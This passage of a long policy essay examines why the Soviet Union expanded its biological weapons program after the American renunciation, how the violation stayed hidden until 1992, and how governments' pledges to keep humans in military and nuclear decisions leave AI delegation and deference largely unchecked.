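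The weapons fit this guess fairly well. Leitenberg points out that the Soviet spray systems and bomblets could not reach the continental United States except Alaska. They could reach China, Europe and the American forces in Europe. He also found no evidence of a finished germ warhead for an intercontinental missile. If Soviet leaders had mainly wanted to match a hidden American program, they would probably have tried harder to build a weapon that could strike American cities. Alibek and Handelman describe a meeting in 1988 about putting anthrax on SS-18 missiles, but that was about seventeen years after the expansion began.

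To the extent that Soviet generals wanted the program because of China, American disarmament could not have removed their reason for it. Even if the General Staff had trusted Nixon completely, it would still have had to defend the border with China.

The habit of copying American technology is harder to separate from fear of American weapons. Former planners told Hines's team that the Soviet military developed most new systems in reaction to American ones. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of research in the new germ program followed work already visible in the American program before 1969. But Soviet officers could copy old American work, or want a technique invented by American civilian laboratories, without believing that the Americans were still making germ weapons. The fourth view is therefore strongest as a claim about Nixon's renunciation. Some of what Americans did still mattered,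 since Ovchinnikov's whole case rested on the progress of Western biology.

There is also older evidence of real concern about an American threat. The secret decree of August 1967 that Garthoff traced came at least two years before Ovchinnikov's memorandum, so Ovchinnikov did not invent the threat. He and Smirnov may have kept appealing to an old fear after the reason for it had gone.

### What the dates allow

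Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of the expansion to the very end of 1971, before the Americans had finished destroying their stocks and before Petrovsky's visit. Ovchinnikov had written his memorandum earlier, possibly before the destruction began, so the physical evidence of American disarmament probably came too late to influence his proposal. This sequence fits the fourth view, but Soviet officials may also have sincerely doubted that the Americans were disarming, because there was still little physical evidence of it in 1971.

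Alibek and Handelman give later dates, saying that Ovchinnikov approached the defence ministry in 1972 and Brezhnev issued his secret decree in 1973. If they are right, Soviet leaders went ahead after the Americans had destroyed their stocks and shown Petrovsky around, which makes honest ignorance less likely. Alibek was a student at the time and learned the story afterwards, so his dates deserve less weight than those of historians who compared many accounts. But he may be describing a real later step, since Zilinskas cites a Central Committee decision of June 1973 on the directorate that ran the new program. Further decrees followed in 1981 and 1985.

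The later decrees matter more than the exact date of the first because each gave Soviet leaders an occasion to ask whether the American program still existed. By 1985 their intelligence services had searched for it for more than a decade without finding a single site. The leaders could have kept believing that it was well hidden, but a government acting mainly out of fear would have had good reason to check again, and no known document shows that the Soviet government did.

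### Who knew that the Americans had stopped

Zilinskas has no doubt that the directors of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, knew the truth, because they saw the raw reports. Other officials depended on what the services chose to pass on. The GRU often gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures on American forces, which the General Staff used to win money from the Politburo. Politburo members had no independent way to check the information they received. Scientists heard KGB briefings that, according to CISSM, never included evidence.

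This is a plausible account of how false information could have reached Brezhnev, but it rests on the GRU's behaviour in other cases. No intelligence summary about American germ weapons from these years is public. The informed spies and the uninformed politicians were not entirely separate groups either. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB from 1967, was also a member of the Politburo, at first without a vote. If he knew that the American program had ended, then at least one Politburo member knew it.

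Later leaders had better information but did not simply end the program. Leitenberg reports that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. Mikhail Gorbachev knew the program was illegal while denying it to Western leaders. Yet even he received doubtful information. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent him a memorandum on the program. According to CISSM, it included the claim that the United States was doing the same. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the officers in charge advised Boris Yeltsin to continue the program.

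That advice is some of the best evidence for the fourth view, since the officers still wanted the program after the confrontation that had justified it was over. It is weaker evidence about 1971, because Gorbachev inherited a large violation that would embarrass him if he admitted it, while Brezhnev could have refused to start one.

### Sincere, induced and pretended disbelief

Soviet leaders might have considered the evidence they had and sincerely disbelieved Nixon. Subordinates might have misled them into disbelieving him. Or the leaders might have known that the American program was over, pretended to disbelieve him, and expanded their own program anyway. Washington would have needed a different response in each case.

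If the disbelief was sincere, a better signal might have worked, provided it was something a cheating government would not risk and it came before the end of 1971. In Sergei Rogov's opinion, though, the Soviet military would have rejected any proof, so even this signal would have failed. The evidence for sincere disbelief is strongest for scientists and middle-ranking officers, who did not make the decision.

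If the Soviet program's supporters were encouraging disbelief in the American renunciation, public demonstrations would have been much less useful. Soviet diplomats and spies could have watched the Americans destroy every bomb, and the program's supporters would still have written the summary for Brezhnev. Washington would have had to reach him directly or help the sceptics in his defence ministry. Those sceptics already doubted that germ weapons were useful, so secret American studies that reached the same conclusion might have interested them more than a tour of Fort Detrick. This is speculative, and Soviet officers might have dismissed the studies as a trick. It would have been simpler for Washington not to send false reports of a secret American program through double agents, because those reports gave Smirnov's side material it could use.

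If Soviet leaders were only pretending to doubt that the United States had given up biological weapons, proof would not have changed their minds and might even have done harm. A leader who wants an advantage has more reason to build a weapon once he is certain that his rival has given it up. CISSM lists the desire for an advantage as one possible motive, and cites Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, for the view that Soviet policy was "pure cynical deception". Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as reportedly telling the Politburo in 1971 that the country would cooperate with the capitalists for a while but "continue massive military programs". The remark does not mention germ weapons, and the quotation comes from a later American intelligence article. Only a greater risk of exposure, or a penalty they cared about, would have deterred leaders who thought this way.

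Different people probably fell into different groups. The heads of the intelligence services are the most likely to have pretended, and some generals may well have believed what the services told them. Brezhnev may not fit any of the three groups. He disliked thinking about military questions and trusted his academicians, so he could have approved the program without forming an opinion about Nixon's honesty. That seems at least as likely as his having concluded that Nixon was lying, and it would mean the Americans had nobody at the top to persuade with their signals.

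### The documents that would settle it

Nobody who took part in the decision has described it on the record, and the available Central Committee papers begin fifteen years after it. FAS reports that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the program, and that Leitenberg and Zilinskas still counted the motive for it among the questions they could not resolve. According to CISSM, none of the accounts of the memorandum or of the Central Committee's decision mentions the false American reports. This may mean that the reports mattered little, but people retelling a document from memory could easily leave out a supporting detail.

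The memorandum would show how much Ovchinnikov's argument relied on an American threat, and whether he described that threat as a fact or a forecast. The 1971 edict and its attached papers would establish the date and show what the General Staff wanted the weapons for. The CIA produced a study called "What did the Soviets think after 1969?", which might contain testimony from defectors that historians have not seen.

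The most useful documents would be the KGB and GRU reports on American germ weapons from 1969 to 1973, both the raw versions and the summaries that went to Brezhnev. If the spies reported that the program had ended but Brezhnev was told that it continued, someone misled the leadership. If the spies also reported that it continued, the leaders probably believed it. If Brezhnev read that the Americans had stopped and approved the expansion anyway, further proof from Washington would not have changed his mind.

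## How long the violation stayed hidden and whether it harmed the United States

The four views also differ on how long a violation of this size could stay hidden and how much it hurt the United States, which had kept its promise. Neither question depends on Soviet motives, which remain uncertain. An unverified treaty is only a modest risk if cheating is soon discovered or does little harm.

The United States did not publicly accuse the Soviet Union of violating the BWC until 1980, almost eight years after the two governments signed it. A defector from the program described it more than nine years later, and the Russian government admitted the violation only in 1992.

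### What Western analysts could see

Western intelligence on the program was poor while the Soviet government was building it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by FAS, found American intelligence reporting thin for the years before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s, and slightly better for the 1980s. Many reports are still secret, so analysts may have known more than the public record shows.

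American analysts sometimes went wrong by looking for a copy of the American program. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives the example of Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet army had tested germs since the 1930s. Captured German files had identified the island as a test site, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed a guarded military facility. But in 1965 the analysts declined to call it a germ weapons site because its test grids looked small and badly defined beside those at American proving grounds, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed it only as a "candidate".

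American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet thinking. In 1969 the CIA estimated that Soviet commanders were sceptical of germ weapons because the effects were slow and unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. Nixon's advisers had much the same objections to the American weapons. According to Smithson, British and American officials continued to believe until 1989 that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. The reasoning that made renunciation sensible for Washington therefore also led its analysts to underestimate Moscow's interest in the weapons.

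In the 1980s the analysts came closer to the truth, identifying at least seven military facilities and the council that supervised the research. They also agreed that Soviet scientists were trying to genetically engineer germs. But they had trouble convincing their colleagues. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because the analysts had gone beyond the evidence too often. Cross and Carus report that a former director of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates American intelligence estimates, called the misjudgment of the Soviet program the most significant US intelligence failure of the Cold War.

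### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that foreigners needed special permission to visit. At least 68 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the news reached the West. In October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report, without details, that a germ accident had killed thousands. CIA analysts had heard from an émigré that 40 to 60 people had died, but they thought there was too little evidence to blame illegal weapons.

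Early in 1980 the same newspaper reported an explosion at a secret military site near the city. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. They recognised the evidence in the satellite images only after émigrés had told them where and when to look.

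In March 1980 the DIA compiled the accounts of four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin, which suggested that they had inhaled spores.

The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A local epidemiologist had given doctors this explanation about ten days after the accident, and the state news agency TASS repeated it in March 1980 in an article called "A Germ of Lying". The cover story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

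The Soviet account persuaded Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger. The CIA asked him to examine its evidence, and he found it weak. American analysts thought some of the later victims had caught anthrax from contaminated meat, but he saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the informants. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also had grounds for distrusting the intelligence agencies. The Reagan administration was accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he took part in helped to show that the charge was unsubstantiated. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

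Even proof that the anthrax came from Compound 19 would not have established a violation, because the BWC allows a country to keep anthrax for defensive research. The amount released therefore mattered as much as its source, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could measure it.

Meselson changed his mind after the Soviet Union dissolved and Russia let him in. He led a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Tissue that local doctors had kept from the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team worked out where each victim had been at the time and compared those locations with wind records. Nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip running southeast from Compound 19. Meselson published the result in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

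Experts still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, little enough that the work could have been defensive. American analysts thought it must have been pounds, and in 1986 the DIA had put it at 10 kilograms, more than a million times Meselson's lowest figure. Smithson gives about 100 grams. The dispute matters less now that people from the program have explained that the anthrax escaped because maintenance staff at a production plant failed to replace a filter.

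The accident gave the West a specific event to ask about but did not stop the program. Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, later said that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had told the defence minister to scrap the facilities there. Yeltsin believed this was done, then learned that the laboratories had moved instead. Wampler and Blanton report that the Stepnogorsk plant replaced the lost production.

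### Pasechnik and the argument in the Kremlin

After defecting to Britain in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik described the size of Biopreparat and its work on genetically engineered germs, which satellite images had not shown. The British government shared his account with Washington, but President Bush did not mention it to Gorbachev at the Malta summit, about five weeks after the defection. Hoffman lists other pressing issues, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's waning power at home.

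American officials were slow to learn from defectors. When Ken Alibek arrived in 1992, an army scientist dismissed his description of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy". According to Smithson, officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the interviews. Sergei Popov, another leading Soviet weapons scientist, said intelligence officers waited eight years after his arrival to question him and then showed little interest in his past work.

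Soviet officials knew how much Pasechnik could reveal, and the Kremlin papers that Hoffman published show them arguing about what to admit. In December 1989 they decided to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution that was slightly more open. It proposed that Moscow say it was investigating the outbreak and offer to exchange some information with the United States.

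Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He insisted that there had been no accident at the base, and argued that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members complained that he should not have circulated it.

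Yazov's argument shows how a long violation can become harder to end. By 1990 even a partial admission would have exposed years of false statements, including those of officials still in office. The diplomats gave way within a week, although their foreign minister favoured better relations with the West.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, privately delivered a joint protest. Zaikov sent Gorbachev his selective memorandum on the program the next day. Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze two days later, as they drove to a monastery outside Moscow. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so". Bush discussed it with Gorbachev at Camp David in June. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the flat denial that Shevardnadze took to his next meeting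 with Baker. Shevardnadze later hinted at the episode in his memoirs, writing, "Lying is always unproductive."

The Soviet Union did not confess in response to the protests, but after long negotiations it let British and American experts visit several sites in January 1991. Smithson reports that the Politburo had planned to show them only carefully cleaned facilities, and that Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume afterwards. Staff hid equipment and memorised cover stories, but the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived.

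### Yeltsin's admission and the inspections that failed

Yeltsin had less reason than Gorbachev to protect the secret. He led a new government that needed Western help, and he believed the KGB and the army had lied to him about deaths in his own region. In February 1992 he told Bush the American accusations were right. In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would observe the treaty, and in May he said in an interview, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." That September a deputy foreign minister acknowledged an offensive program that had run from 1946 until March 1992.

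In the same month, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the statement that promised access to Russian facilities. Western experts eventually saw seven research and production sites, including those visited in 1991, but none that belonged to the army. They found test chambers built for explosions, buildings protected by earth banks, and more safety equipment than the work their hosts described required. The agreement also gave Russia the right to visit foreign sites, and Russian negotiators used this to delay. They wanted detailed rules in place before any military institute opened to visitors, and they asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. By 1996 the arrangement had collapsed. Smithson blames the American and British governments for applying too little pressure, though both had reason to fear weakening Yeltsin.

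United Nations inspectors in Iraq did better in the same years. Smithson estimates that Iraq's germ program employed about 500 people, compared with about 65,000 in the Soviet one. Iraqi officials also hid documents and invented civilian explanations for their plants, but the inspectors kept returning, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, whereas Russia still had nuclear weapons and could refuse inspections. The Iraqi case shows that inspectors can uncover a hidden germ program, but it is hard to imagine the Soviet Union accepting such inspections in 1972.

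The Soviet program came to light mainly because of a neglected filter, a defector and the collapse of the Soviet Union, none of which any American policy in 1972 could have counted on. The usual methods states use to watch each other played a secondary part. Satellites supported émigrés' reports. Diplomats had little beyond Sverdlovsk to protest about until Pasechnik arrived, and their visits then largely confirmed what he had said. The full admission came from a government that had replaced the one responsible.

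### Russia's position today

Russian officials began to retreat from Yeltsin's admission almost at once. In a 1992 declaration to the other members of the BWC, Russia said that the Soviet program had never achieved anything of military significance, and its diplomats went back to blaming meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defence ministry's biological directorate, offered a new theory, that someone had staged the outbreak to discredit the institute. He told a newspaper that he had compared three explanations by computer and that this one was the best. According to NDU Press (2023), Vladimir Putin denied the existence of the illegal programs in 1999, and the official denial still stands.

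The American government believes Russia is violating the treaty now. Cross and Carus report that the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) lists Russia and North Korea as having offensive programs. Smithson says the assessment describes Russia as "extensively modernizing" sites it inherited from the Soviet program.

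One of these is Sergiev Posad-6, a military institute near Moscow that Western inspectors never entered. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, cites an October 2024 *Washington Post* report on satellite images of ten new buildings there. Several looked like laboratories for very dangerous germs, though the images cannot show what the buildings are for. Construction seems to have started in the months after Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022.

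A recent death in Siberia has raised similar doubts. In autumn 2026 a 28-year-old researcher at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of an infection that the authorities still had not identified two weeks later. They ruled out pneumonic plague and denied any breach of safety rules, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington had warned Moscow that its silence violated its international health obligations. Russia's anti-plague institutes do public health work, but the Soviet government also used some of them to look for germs that might make weapons. Nothing made public connects the death with weapons, but outsiders face the same difficulty as in 1979, because they depend on a government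 with a record of lying about such things to tell them the cause.

Russia also alleges that military work took place at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026, its Defence Ministry said that newly released American papers supported this claim, as reported in Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous germs. Such studies are legal if their purpose is peaceful, so the map does not prove a violation in Ukraine, just as new buildings do not prove one in Russia.

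### What the weapons could have done in a war

The late discovery of the program would have mattered most if the Soviet Union had gone to war with the United States before 1989. Most of what outsiders know about Soviet plans for such a war comes from Alibek. In Smithson's summary, the military intended to strike some American and NATO targets with both nuclear and biological weapons in a total war, and others with only one of the two. It planned to use deadly contagious diseases against distant targets, and diseases meant mainly to incapacitate against reinforcements 100 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Alibek said he and the general in charge of the program had revised the list in 1989.

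Cross and Carus are more doubtful. Relying on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, they find so little evidence of a doctrine that they question whether the military had one for the battlefield. Both accounts could be right, because officers can match diseases to types of target without deciding when commanders should use them or what the attack would achieve.

The sources also differ on delivery. Smithson repeats Alibek's statement that the Soviet Union decided in 1988 to arm the SS-18, an intercontinental missile with several warheads, with smallpox and plague, and that a single missile could have killed half the people in a city of eight million. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system, so the estimate is for a weapon that did not exist. The medium-range bombers that could carry germ bombs or spray tanks mainly threatened Europe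 and the American troops there.

American nuclear weapons probably protected the United States well against an open attack. Soviet leaders who planned to use germs alongside nuclear weapons would already have accepted nuclear retaliation, so a threat to retaliate with germs as well would hardly have changed their minds. If they had attacked, disease would have killed some survivors of the explosions.

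Deterrence was less certain in Europe. If Soviet aircraft had made thousands of NATO soldiers ill during a war, before either side had used nuclear weapons, an American president might have been unwilling to start a nuclear war in reply, and Soviet planners might have guessed this. General Wheeler had raised this problem in 1969. But the United States still had chemical weapons, which gave the president another option and would have worked faster than germs.

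A secret attack would have been the hardest to deter. Pasechnik suggested that Soviet doctrine may have included covertly spreading disease in cities so that Moscow could deny responsibility. The National Security Council staff had recognised in 1969 that American germ weapons would not help against an unknown attacker, and the Sverdlovsk outbreak shows how difficult it might have been to identify one. It happened beside a military germ laboratory, yet scientists argued for more than a decade about whether it was natural. Still, a Soviet leader who ordered a secret attack would have risked nuclear war if anyone involved had revealed it.

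### What the program cost without a war

The Soviet program killed people even though the Soviet Union never fought the United States. Besides the deaths at Sverdlovsk, Smithson attributes a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh town of Aralsk to an open-air weapons test, and describes the death of a Biopreparat scientist who pricked himself with a contaminated needle in 1988. The known victims were Soviet, but an accident with a contagious disease could have spread much further. The danger from smallpox grew as the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972 and other countries followed as the disease disappeared, while Soviet scientists continued to prepare it as a weapon. Americans therefore faced some risk even if no one decided to attack them.

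When the Soviet economy collapsed, tens of thousands of people who knew how to make germ weapons faced losing their income. The United States paid to demolish the weapons plant at Stepnogorsk and to help other institutes move to civilian work. Iran tried to recruit scientists from two of the main Biopreparat institutes in 1997. Only about a dozen specialists are known to have gone to Iran, none of them from the four most important institutes. But knowledge is harder to track than equipment, and some transfers may have gone unnoticed.

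The damage to trust is easier to see. The Reagan administration's two main accusations about biological weapons in the 1980s concerned Sverdlovsk and yellow rain. The first was right, but the weakness of the second gave scientists a reason to doubt both. Without investigators whom both sides accepted, it was hard to tell a true charge from a false one, and the Soviet government could answer each by accusing the United States of trying to wreck the treaty. After 1992, anyone who opposed an arms control agreement could point out that the Soviet Union had broken one for almost twenty years with little penalty.

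But other countries did not rush to copy the Soviet example. Cross and Carus estimate that the number of states with offensive programs peaked at ten at most, in the late 1970s, and that today's number would be historically low even if it included Iran and China. The violation seems to have weakened confidence in promises more than it reduced the number of countries keeping them.

### Sound policy or luck

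Cross and Carus's explanation for these low numbers supports the claim that the honest side lost little. They argue that states have mostly avoided germ weapons because the weapons are not very useful, and less because of moral disapproval. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programs since 1900. Most of these programs employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan, in its war against China, has used germs on a large scale. Cross and Carus reason that more governments would have used the weapons if they had found them valuable.

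Lack of use is weak evidence that a weapon has no military value. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet several governments consider theirs essential. Weapons meant for a total war would have stayed in storage whether or not they were useful, because that war never came. Cross and Carus call the Soviet program an anomaly, with tens of thousands of staff and munitions that probably worked, so the poor record of small programs is weak evidence about it. Yuri Kalinin, the director of Biopreparat, reportedly saw germ weapons as a way to gain a surprise advantage at a fraction of the cost of other weapons.

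Even if Soviet germ weapons were useful, the United States needed only to be no worse off without its own. The renunciation would have harmed it if Soviet leaders had feared American germ weapons in a situation where they did not fear American nuclear or chemical weapons, and nothing in the known record suggests that they did. Nixon's decision was therefore sound, even though the CIA had misjudged Soviet intentions.

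The government was much luckier with the Soviet weapons. The intelligence that Nixon had promised missed the largest program, and Laird had planned to cut biological research when the country still needed better vaccines and detectors. The United States escaped serious harm because no war broke out, because Soviet engineers did not finish a germ warhead for their intercontinental missiles, and because Soviet money ran out before the most advanced germs went into production. American officials did not know about the warhead or the advanced germs at the time. Keeping the production plant at Pine Bluff would have changed none of this, but stronger defences and an informant inside Biopreparat ten years earlier would have made the country less dependent on luck.

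## What pledges of human judgment in military command promise and what a rival can see

Several governments have made human-judgment pledges, which are public promises that humans will keep making specified military decisions. How much a rival can learn from a pledge depends on which decisions it covers and whether outsiders can see who makes them. A government that secretly handed military decisions to AI would have much less to hide than the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program, which stayed hidden for years despite having dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff.

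### The nuclear pledges

Nearly all the pledges concern nuclear weapons. The idea of such a pledge entered American policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that urged nuclear powers in 2021 to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the proposal strange. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because officials there had more important things to argue about.

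The wording varies by government. The main texts come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026.

| Date | Government | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Nuclear weapons in general |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Information for leaders and execution of their orders |
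| October 2022 | United States | a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use | The same, for the president |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| November 2025 | China | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unspecified "relevant" weapons |
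| May 2026 | United States | a human in the loop, "in all cases", when "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" nuclear use | Information for the president and execution of orders |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters | Nuclear weapons in general |

India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear powers to endorse it. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

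The joint paper of August 2022 makes one of the broadest pledges, covering the information that reaches leaders as well as the orders they give. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out that the 2022 paper never mentions AI. He also notes that the State Department included the same wording in a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

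The US-Chinese statement of 2024 is much narrower. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the advice that informs that decision or the steps that follow it. Pranay Vaddi, then responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that American officials had worked for a couple of years to get the statement. He considered it a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but said he would not call it an agreement.

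In May 2026 the American promise changed slightly, from requiring a human for every critical action in informing the president to requiring one for informing him in general. On a strict reading, one person somewhere in the chain would now be enough. The change may just be an abbreviation, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation of the old policy. The narrower version Congress adopted in its defence act for 2025 refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions but leaves out the advice he receives.

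Russia described its current practice but made no explicit promise about the future. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but without such a term nobody can say what would count as a violation. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders, so it is hard to know what a "decisive role" for humans means in Russia.

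These are all policy statements, which a government can change without anyone else's consent. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

### The US-Chinese understanding of November 2026

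In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the need to consider more carefully the risks of military AI beyond its use in nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese account of the talks quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Hours earlier, Donald Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

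They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar contrast, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation. The next day, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

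Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". "Any military decisions" would include even a single drone strike, while the later statement would cover only the launch of a major operation. Both versions require only that a human be involved in the decision, not that a human make it.

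Bessent was answering questions on television, so his exact words may not matter much. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The narrower reading is more likely, because the United States has long opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. McGuire told ChinaTalk that refusing all fully autonomous weapons was probably not militarily workable. The agreement still matters because it covers conventional war, where armies already use AI heavily.

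### What the pledges leave out

The phrase "in the loop" comes from conventional weapons. Under the Defense Department's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon can attack only specific targets that an operator has selected and authorised. If the weapon can attack without permission but an operator can stop it, the human is "on the loop". The definition fits a drone better than a president, because a president chooses among options that other people and their software have prepared.

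The nuclear powers have not agreed on a replacement. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that governments have not said which actions are "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. Some governments may think a human on the loop is enough. Governments also define nuclear command and control differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for watching events, planning and directing forces.

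The pledges do not keep AI out of nuclear command systems either. McGuire says people often think they do, and he expects AI to be very useful for detecting attacks. In his view, only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Vaddi gave an example of how much might be delegated to machines in thirty years or so. A president approves "option 1A", an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the individual targets. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems with that kind of autonomy today. Vaddi's example would satisfy the 2024 statement, because the president makes the decision to attack. The 2022 and 2026 American texts seem to require more, because they also cover execution.

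Strategic advice is a larger gap. Shanahan worries about AI in systems that nobody classes as nuclear, such as the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017. Their output may pass through several intelligence reports before it reaches a president, who might not know that AI had influenced them. The Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and many more ordinary networks feed into them. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits the more inventive ones. A human would still make the choice, but only among the options listed.

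Conventional strikes can also create a nuclear crisis. In May 2025 India attacked a Pakistani air base near nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues say use AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. India's promise about nuclear decisions does not cover how conventional missiles are guided. Pakistan supports human control, but its officers would still have just as little time to think, which is a strong reason to rely on machines.

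AI has spread fastest in areas that the nuclear pledges do not cover. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although it has done some work on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. The Pentagon is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

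### Delegation and deference

A government can give AI control over a military decision in two ways. Under delegation, an AI system makes a decision that a human would otherwise make. Under deference, a human formally decides but in practice adopts what the system recommends. The pledges restrict some kinds of delegation but have little effect on deference.

Suppose an air force headquarters uses an AI system to pick targets from drone video and intelligence reports, and an officer must approve each strike. During an eight-hour shift the system recommends 200 strikes, which leaves the officer less than two and a half minutes for each. The system has usually been right, the officer is tired, and checking a recommendation means searching through the reports behind it. The officer approves all 200. If 10 recommendations were mistaken, aircraft carry out the same 10 mistaken strikes as if the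 system had given the orders itself. The government can still truthfully report that it kept a promise to have a human in the loop, because the officer authorised every strike.

But a careful officer would also have approved all 200 recommendations if they had all been sound, so the approvals alone do not prove deference. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the officer had enough time and information to notice. An army could test its own officers by slipping known errors into the recommendations, but a rival would have to trust the army's report of the results.

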